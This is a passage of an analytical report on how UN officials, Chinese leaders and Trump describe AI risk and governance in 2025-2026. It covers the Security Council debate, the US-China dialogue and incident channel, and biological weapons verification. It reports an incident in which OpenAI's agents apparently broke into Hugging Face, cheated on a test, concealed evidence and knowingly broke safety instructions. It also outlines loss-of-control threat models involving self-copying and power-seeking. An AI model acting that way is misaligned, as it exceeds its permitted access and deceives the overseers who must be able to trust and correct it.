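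The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, just before the Geneva meeting. "The potential benefits of AI are enormous," the members wrote, but they found that rapid progress left no assurance that anyone could prevent harm. Ressa said they had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members linked several deaths that had already occurred to chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. They were also concerned about cyberattacks, biological threats and losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

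### How likely the panel thinks catastrophe is

The Associated Press wrote that Guterres came to the Assembly with a new UN report on "a slight but real potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm". The report is probably *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the day before. The panel did not call the danger slight or estimate its size in its press release for the brief, and it declined to predict a severe loss of control.

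The brief gives more detail on how control might fail. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often fix that by making it more competent. A misaligned system is capable, but its actions "consistently work together to achieve a goal" that conflicts with what its user wants. Making it better at planning can "strengthen the unwanted behavior". The panel considers the Hugging Face incident an example, because OpenAI's agents pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. These passages appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

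The incident shows that this mechanism can operate in practice, but one incident that people stopped is not enough to estimate how often it would end in catastrophe. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

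On its page about the July report, the United Nations quotes Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". This does not imply that he thinks such harm is likely. People also quote the panel as saying that AI could cause such harm, and the UNRIC timeline attributes the quoted words to the whole panel. But given the panel's rule about consensus, Bengio's statement does not necessarily express what all 40 members think.

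The panel's account of the problem also differs from Guterres's. If the danger is technology without accountability, governments can reduce it by making companies answer for what they build. Accountability would give a company a strong reason to fix basic security failures like those at OpenAI, but the company would still have to learn how to train an agent that never acquires unwanted goals. The panel said that the problem was "not only a question of speed", because nobody knows whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand them and plan around them. Slowing down would help only if researchers used the extra time to solve that problem. Guterres asked for additional safeguards as well as pacing, so the two accounts are compatible, but the panel's makes the task look harder.

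### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency that month and called a meeting on AI for the day after the farewell speech. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the monitoring group Security Council Report.

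Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei thought badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke remotely.

Bengio was harder on the industry, saying that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He said they claimed to be trapped in a race, but that the race was "the product of choices" they had made themselves. He knew many people suspected that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. That is a good answer about the events of the summer, but it does not show whether the companies' claims about the future are true.

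Bengio also called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Arab News, and asked governments to license frontier AI. Both statements go beyond the brief his panel had published two days earlier. Because he co-chairs the panel, diplomats could easily have taken his own views for the panel's.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the AI companies were admitting that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he told the Council. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. Miliband relied partly on developers' testimony, as Sunak had in 2023, but he went further than Sunak, who had been wary of rushing to regulate.

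France's Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that the international community must regulate AI, as it had regulated the atom, to get the most from it and avoid the worst. The atomic precedent is less encouraging than he implied, because the first plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". This rejected both the pacing and the framework that Guterres had requested. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate by sharing best practices. The panel's members had also urged governments to invest in technical expertise, because many cannot evaluate advanced models themselves. The disagreement is over whether national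 expertise is enough when a failure can cross borders.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. His position was closer to Guterres's than Kratsios's was, though favouring cooperation does not commit a country to letting foreigners inspect its laboratories.

Neither the Associated Press nor Hürriyet Daily News quoted Russia, the fifth permanent member, or any of the ten elected members. Their views matter too, because a Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

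### A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

Amodei made the narrowest proposal of the day. He asked countries to agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do. He also wanted common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

Much of this ban exists already. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons by any method, so it covers weapons designed with AI's help. Members must also prevent anyone on their territory from making them. A new treaty that only restated these rules for AI would send a political signal but change the law very little.

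The convention prohibits weapons but has no rules on how much a chatbot may help someone before a weapon exists. A new agreement could add more by putting duties on model developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological skills and restricting those that have them. Borenstein and Peltz describe the proposal in similar terms, as an agreement on "not letting AI build biological weapons", whereas Hürriyet Daily News describes a ban on using AI to develop them. A ban on use would apply to attackers, who are already breaking the law, while a rule about what AI may do would apply to companies that may not be breaking any law now.

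The other gain would be verification, which the convention has no system for. Checking a model is in some ways easier than checking a country's laboratories, because evaluators can put the same questions to every model they have access to. But they would learn only what the model can do, not what someone is doing with it in private. Vaccine and weapons research also overlap, which would complicate the tests, and someone could download a model that had passed and remove its safeguards.

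Press reports of the meeting do not mention any government publicly backing Amodei's proposed ban, though the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had suggested a similar prohibition. The ban would require little of Anthropic, which says it already blocks such requests, while its less careful competitors would have to change. That is no reason to reject it. The ban is probably the easiest place for rival governments to start, since the United States and China both belong to the 1972 convention and neither would have to give up anything it says it wants. Kratsios's objection to new global structures would apply to an inspectorate, but not necessarily to a short agreement that national testing bodies carried out.

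### No decision

The meeting does not appear to have produced a decision, which is unsurprising for a briefing. News reports mention speeches but no resolution, joint statement or vote. The United States could have vetoed any resolution that created the oversight Guterres wanted.

A group of willing countries could proceed without the United States, but they would leave out most of the industry. According to the panel's July report, 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

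The Stimson Center, an American think tank, had raised a deeper doubt after the Council's 2025 debate, pointing out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that many of its procedures date from the age of the telegram, while AI can change faster than diplomats can agree. That criticism applies more to detailed rules, which could be out of date before the Council adopted them, than to a duty to report incidents, which would remain useful as models changed. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, was less critical after the 2026 meeting. He said the UN was not in the driver's seat, but "it hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

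### Guterres's answers to the five questions

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What harm? | "Runaway" AI, which he calls an existential threat, and weapons that decide whom to kill. He also calls inequality existential, so the word does not establish that he expects AI to cause extinction. |
| By what route? | Chiefly loss of control, and people handing decisions to machines. He raised the link with biotechnology in 2023. |
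| How likely? | He gives no figure. |
| On whose evidence? | The warnings of AI developers and the work of the scientific panel, which supports his concern about control but does not predict a catastrophe. |
| What action? | Shared information and testing, "responsible pacing", a ban on autonomous weapons, and work towards a risk framework with independent oversight. |

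## China's leaders on keeping AI under human control

China first warned the Security Council about AI in July 2023, at the Council's first meeting on the subject. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) argued that ethical principles should stop the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse", because its effects might go beyond what people can understand. His successor, Fu Cong, developed this warning in September 2026, when he asked the Council for emergency response mechanisms. China's most senior leaders have said similar things since Zhang's speech, mostly in general terms, while the detailed descriptions of disaster come from their officials and scientists.

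### From Davos to the White House

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino". The term means a large, obvious danger that people ignore until it is too late. Ding also argued that safety measures would let China move fast, comparing them to a car's brakes, which a driver has to trust before accelerating.

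Three months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. At the same session he said China's AI hardware and software should be "controllable" too, but there he meant that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. The word can have either meaning in Chinese texts about AI, depending on what the speaker intended.

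Xi was clearer at the White House on 24 September 2026, when he said that China and the United States had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". He also put AI first among the subjects they should discuss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). In the talks that followed, he proposed working together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Eight weeks later, in Shenzhen, he again asked Trump to help prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

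Xi mentions both misuse and loss of control but describes neither. In his remarks at the two summits, as Chinese state media reported them, he did not mention pandemics, biological weapons or human extinction, or give an example of how people might lose control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

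Before his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Xi sounded more worried than that, but he had not asked for any particular limit on AI, so nothing he said in public proved Trump wrong.

### The governance framework of 2025

China's national cybersecurity emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework describes the dangers that Xi only mentions.

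On misuse, the drafters point out that developers train models on very broad material, including knowledge relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists or terrorists could use a model to obtain that knowledge and then to design and make a weapon. Sunak put much the same danger first in 2023. The drafters move quickly from knowledge to weapons, but the Active Site trial suggests that this step is difficult.

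The framework does not rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities, after which a system might acquire resources and copy itself without permission, seek power, and compete with people for control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's principles, and it calls for people to keep the final say over important decisions.

The framework is non-binding guidance, so a company can ignore it without committing an offence. It is good evidence of what Chinese officials worry about but much weaker evidence of what Chinese developers do. Xi may leave such details to specialists because, if he listed the dangers himself, people would ask whether Chinese models pose them.

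### Development, blocs and the United Nations

Chinese officials usually add that the risks of AI are no excuse for holding other countries back. In 2023 Zhang wanted all countries, especially developing ones, to take part in governing AI. He also accused "a certain developed country" of forming "exclusive clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. He didn't name the United States, but its export restrictions fit the description.

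The complaint about clubs has some basis. China signed the declaration at Bletchley four months after Zhang's speech, but it was not on the list for the next day's discussion of safety testing, even though it might build dangerous models itself.

The complaint also serves China's interest in buying chips. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. It also warned against politicising technology and dividing the world into blocs. Export restrictions need not rule out an agreement, as Cold War treaties showed, but a country that cannot buy the chips has less reason to let the seller inspect how it uses the ones it has.

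China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on the Monday after the Washington summit, while calling talks with the United States an "important pathway". China has a veto in the Security Council, so it would risk less in the UN than in a group run by Washington. Whatever China's motives, the proposal appeals to countries without an AI industry because it would give them a say too.

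Beijing has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. They presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI and bring national rules closer together, which is very different from the inspection agency Kissinger and Allison imagined.

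### Concern or positioning?

Some researchers think China's leaders are worried about AI, and others think the leaders talk about risk mainly to gain influence and weaken American restrictions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, combined the two views in 2024, arguing that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition.

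Chinese officials' actions at home are the best evidence of real concern, since they have no foreign audience to impress there. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI security risks. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including biological misuse and loss of control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's words in Washington reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology.

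The chatbot assessments are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. They focus on content that Chinese law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so a chatbot could pass them and still know enough virology to be dangerous.

Xi also had a commercial reason to be agreeable. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States stepped up its efforts to keep advanced AI technology from China. Xi met Trump at the airport and hugged him, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of their talks. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

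It is hard to explain an emergency plan for China's own officials as diplomacy, so at least part of the concern is probably real. It does not extend to slowing down. After Amodei and Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November 2026, prominent Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, gives their reasons:

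- Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals.
- Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, not powerful people with interests of their own. He proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation.
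- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, had already begun. He still preferred monitoring to slowing down.

Xue's position is the hardest to defend. If AI is already improving itself, the people monitoring it may have less and less time to understand each new model, which is the main argument for slowing down. Gao's rule has a similar problem, because someone has to discover that a system can change its own goals before anyone can restrict it.

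### The US–China dialogue

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments announced the dialogue on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

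They described it differently from the start:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| AI talks held in September, before the summit | Preparation for a first session in November | The first session |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry kept using "AI". Bessent had also used "AI" earlier that week, when he called the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The term "super intelligence" could mislead people, because the dialogue also covers AI that companies already sell.

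The channel used for the September talks matters more than the disagreement over them. China's commerce ministry said China and the US had held them under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In May, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings so that the AI talks would go better, but it is difficult to keep the two apart when trade negotiators run both.

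#### The incident channel

The researcher Christopher LaRoche makes the best case for the channel. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test, as OpenAI's did in the summer, and got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction". A call might prevent retaliation after such an accident, though it would not prevent the accident itself.

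The White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, points out that the White House also did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. An incident could be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, said the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

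Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November session define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. The two governments would then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what would happen if one of them failed to. These proposals go well beyond anything Xi said. The last is the most demanding because it would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy.

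#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has explained, for example, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

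The dialogue session was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from shortly after the summit, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as upcoming and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th, so it is unclear whether it happened. If the leaders' own conversation counts as the exchange, they met the November deadline, but there was no public sign that they had settled how the incident channel would work.

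### Xi's answers to the five questions

1. **Harm:** "security risks", and "misuse and abuse" of AI. He names no weapon and no disaster, although the framework's drafters name several.
2. **Route:** both misuse and loss of control.
3. **Likelihood:** he gives none. He called the risks "unprecedented" in 2025, which describes how new they are, not how probable.
4. **Evidence:** he cites none in his summit remarks. Chinese officials and researchers have published more detailed accounts of the same dangers.
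5. **Action:** monitoring and emergency planning at home, and dialogue with the United States and a new cooperation body abroad. He has not asked anyone to slow down.

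## Donald Trump at the United Nations, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Donald Trump warned the UN General Assembly about man-made pathogens. His warning was more specific than Xi's, but he wanted to use AI against such pathogens. At the Assembly a year later, he ridiculed people who were afraid of AI.

### The speech of September 2025

Trump spoke for about 55 minutes on 23 September 2025, largely about migration, energy and war. He blamed the covid-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and urged every nation to join him in "ending the development of biological weapons once and for all", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He announced that his administration would enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play "a constructive role", according to ANI's *Trump slams climate science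 at UNGA* (2025).

Trump presented AI mainly as the remedy in this speech. He said it could be dangerous as well as useful, but he did not explain how, and he did not suggest that anyone might use it to create a disease. The speech therefore should not be cited as a presidential warning about pandemics made with AI.

Trump had already shown concern about laboratories in May 2025, when he signed an order on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), warned of "widespread mortality". A fact sheet on the order, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, says that laboratory accidents "likely caused" covid-19. That remains unproven. Many virologists think the virus spread from animals, though nobody has ruled out an accident.

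Even if Trump is right about covid-19, his proposal doesn't address the cause he blames. The convention allows research for peaceful purposes, even when it is risky. Inspectors could verify that no country was making biological weapons and still miss a careless civilian laboratory. The order of May 2025, which restricts what research the American government will pay for, deals with that danger more directly.

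### Why the convention has no verification

When governments negotiated the convention, the Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors. The United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and considered them of little military use, did not insist on inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

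In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and allow visits to them. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American defence work and companies' trade secrets. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on The Trench, a specialist blog about chemical and biological weapons, describes more than two decades of American opposition before Trump's announcement. His promise was therefore a surprise, regardless of the merits of using AI.

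Biological work is also hard to inspect. A chemical arsenal weighs tonnes, but someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Legal and illegal work often differ only in purpose.

### What an AI system could check

AI could speed up work that human analysts already do. Members of the convention are supposed to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories, and a model could compare these with satellite pictures and with scientific papers and shipping records in many languages. It could also search the genetic sequence of a new virus for signs of engineering, or pick out an unusual cluster of illness.

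AI can't analyse information that nobody has collected. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In the 1990s researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A computer could draw that map in seconds, but the researchers first had to visit the city and talk to the families, which they could do only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

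False alarms would be another problem. Suppose that ten of the world's 10,000 laboratories are breaking the convention. A system that flags 90% of violators and 1% of the rest would flag nine laboratories correctly and about 100 wrongly. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever cheating is rare, and someone would still have to visit each flagged laboratory.

Trump described the system as one "that everyone can trust", but Russia and China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model they could not examine. If they could examine it, they might learn how to evade detection. An international body could run the system instead, but governments would have to agree on its powers, and the earlier negotiations failed on that issue.

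### What became of the proposal

The Trench complained that Trump had devoted less than two minutes to the subject, with "little substance". In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the convention's members to stop analysing the details and take advantage of the unexpected political opening. This was sensible advice, since there were few details and Washington had been one of the main obstacles.

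By the end of November 2026, the administration does not appear to have published a design, a budget or a draft agreement for the verification system. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could have discussed one in their working group on strengthening the treaty, which has had verification on its agenda since 2023. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists the subjects of Trump's next General Assembly speech, from Iran and AI to drugs and UN reform, and biological weapons are not among them.

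### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Other members of the administration had already discussed the dangers of AI or explained why they preferred not to. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns still mattered, but that governments should focus on the opportunity. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

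Vance also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. This is a good question, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors whose fees would ruin a small competitor, though a rule that suits a company can still be necessary. The question became more relevant in September 2026, when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei went to the UN to ask for oversight. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted their request with Trump's position.

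In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's officials warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. This was the connection that Trump left out of his UN speech two months later. They proposed three measures:

- Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises.
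- Suppliers would share information about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious.
- The government's AI testing centre would work with security agencies to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones.

These measures are more practical than the verification system, but a condition on federal research money does not apply to a private buyer who receives none. Congress could close that gap, but the screening bill that Panjabi mentioned was stuck in the Senate.

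### The speech of September 2026

By the time Trump returned to the General Assembly, AI had become an issue in the midterm elections, and Amodei had published his appeal for a slower pace. Trump responded on social media on 14 September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The same day, Vance told Americans not to be afraid. Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’* presented his remarks as a call for cautious regulation.

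Trump also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to have the company's models classed as a security risk, and one of its advanced models had faced a temporary ban. So Trump thinks the government should sometimes step in, but he objects to rules that would specify in advance when it will.

At the UN on 22 September he conceded that every major new technology brings challenges, then gave four reasons for rejecting a "globalist scheme" to control this one:

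- **The critics have been wrong before.** The people who had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone.
- **Growth matters more.** He would not "stifle growth" of a technology that many people thought could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.
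- **America is winning.** It led China "by a lot", and he intended to keep it that way.
- **Existing law is enough.** The government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, as Rozen and Slattery (2026), in *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*, reported.

He also said he was renaming the technology "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order making the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". Maalaimalar's *இனி 'AI' அல்ல...'சூப்பர் இன்டலிஜென்ஸ்'*, a Tamil report, says he gave officials 60 days to define the term.

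Under Trump's new usage, in which "superintelligence" means all AI, the prohibition that the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for in 2025 sounds like a ban on every chatbot. Legislators who want rules for the most advanced systems will have to define those systems by what they can do, because the word no longer distinguishes them from other AI.

### The comparison with climate change

Trump had attacked climate forecasts at the UN in 2025 as well, saying they "were made by stupid people", according to The National's *Trump lambasts friend and foe alike in UN address* (2025). In 2026 he extended the argument to AI. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported that he has also linked the warnings about AI to the "same group of people" who promoted what he calls the Russia hoax.

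The "12 years" come from a 2018 UN climate report, in which scientists estimated that warming could pass 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels as early as 2030. They expected more dangerous weather but did not predict that everyone would die, and they said that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the rest of the century. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* reports that scientists now expect the world to cross the 1.5°C threshold within a few years. It also reports that the planet has warmed by about 0.45°C in the past 12 years, whereas Trump told the Assembly that it had been cooling.

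Some people did exaggerate the report. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, said that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later made fun of those who took her literally. Even that deadline was not until about 2030, so Trump was calling a forecast false before the date it gave.

The two groups are also mostly different people. António Guterres warns about both climate change and AI, but none of the people whose warnings started the argument in September wrote the climate report. They were Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies build AI, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic.

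Even if climate forecasts had failed, that would be little evidence about AI, because climate scientists model the physics of the atmosphere, while AI researchers test software. A record of exaggeration is a good reason to give less weight to someone's unsupported opinion, but not to disregard a test result that other people can repeat.

### False alarms, delay and China

Trump's conclusion could be right even though his climate example is bad. People have often been too frightened of new technologies, including AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that moved genes between organisms, partly because they feared creating new diseases.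 No epidemics followed, and the technique gave diabetics a plentiful supply of human insulin.

A sceptic can reasonably conclude that most predictions of technological disaster are wrong and that new ones need strong evidence. But the biologists resumed their work under safety rules, so the episode also suggests that precautions need not hinder research much. And a list of false alarms leaves out the true ones, such as the early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol. The record justifies starting from a low probability, but not ignoring what researchers have found since. Price's point about very large disasters still applies when the probability is low.

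Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. If a one-year pause delayed by a year a treatment that saves 100,000 lives annually, 100,000 people would die who could have been saved. Nobody would know who they were, and politicians rarely get blamed for a cure that arrives late. This is a serious argument against a general pause, but a much weaker one against a safety test that takes a few weeks. Trump talks more about money than medicine. He told Time magazine that "we're making a lot of money with that industry", and that towns which refuse data centres are choosing poverty and crime.

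His argument about China is the most persuasive of the four. If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers could catch up, and Americans would have less influence over how the world builds and uses AI. Kissinger and Allison thought no great power would accept such a risk. But Trump weakens his case by saying America has a big lead, because a country far ahead can spend time on testing with less risk of being overtaken. The UN scientific panel's figures on computing power support his claim about the lead. He could answer that leads in technology disappear quickly, though he would then have to explain how much caution a given lead allows.

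An agreement that bound both the United States and China would also reduce the danger of falling behind, and Trump has not explained why he rules out international limits. He may doubt that anyone could check whether China was complying. That doubt is reasonable, but in 2025 he proposed solving the same problem in biology with an AI system that everyone could trust.

### Prosecutors as a guardrail

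"I have a guardrail," Trump said in the 28 September interview with Time. "If they do bad things, I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," he said, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He wanted companies to police themselves and thought regulation could put them out of business.

Prosecution works best against misuse, such as using a chatbot to plan a murder, which is already a crime. Fear of prison will stop some people from trying. Prosecution works badly when nobody intended the harm. American law against computer break-ins generally applies to people who act intentionally, and it is hard to see who at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors also usually act after the damage is done, which is tolerable for fraud but not for an epidemic.

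Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight in 2025 and issued a more detailed one of his own in June 2026. In December 2025 he also signed an order that restricted the states' ability to regulate AI and let the federal government challenge their laws in court, according to Kommersant.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of the big technology companies at the White House. The guests included Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Silva describes as a one-page voluntary pledge in *Superintelligence Accord* (2026). The pledge covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord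 to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

With the accord, Trump endorsed outside auditors two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail except himself. This was a small change of position because, Maalaimalar reports, the companies accepted only a moral obligation. Panjabi's objection to letting companies judge their own risks also applies to the audits, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but somebody else has to judge whether those rules are good enough.

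A voluntary pledge can still have some effect. Investors and journalists can ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor found. If a company publicly claims to have controls it lacks, regulators might be able to pursue it for misleading its customers. These pressures would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but they make the promise somewhat harder to forget.

### From Washington to Shenzhen and Miami

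Trump sounded more careful in November than he had in September, but his policy had not changed. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he said that super intelligence was almost completely good but had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News, reports that in the same speech he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" and said he would not allow it.

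Trump does accept some arrangements with other governments, including the incident channel with Beijing. The channel is consistent with what he told the UN, because two governments can exchange warnings without giving anyone authority over either of them, but it leaves out every other country.

On 29 November, the day after the 60-day period for defining the new term ended, Trump said its use would be mandatory in the United States, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). He can order officials to use it, but the constitutional protection of free speech would make it very difficult to force anyone else to.

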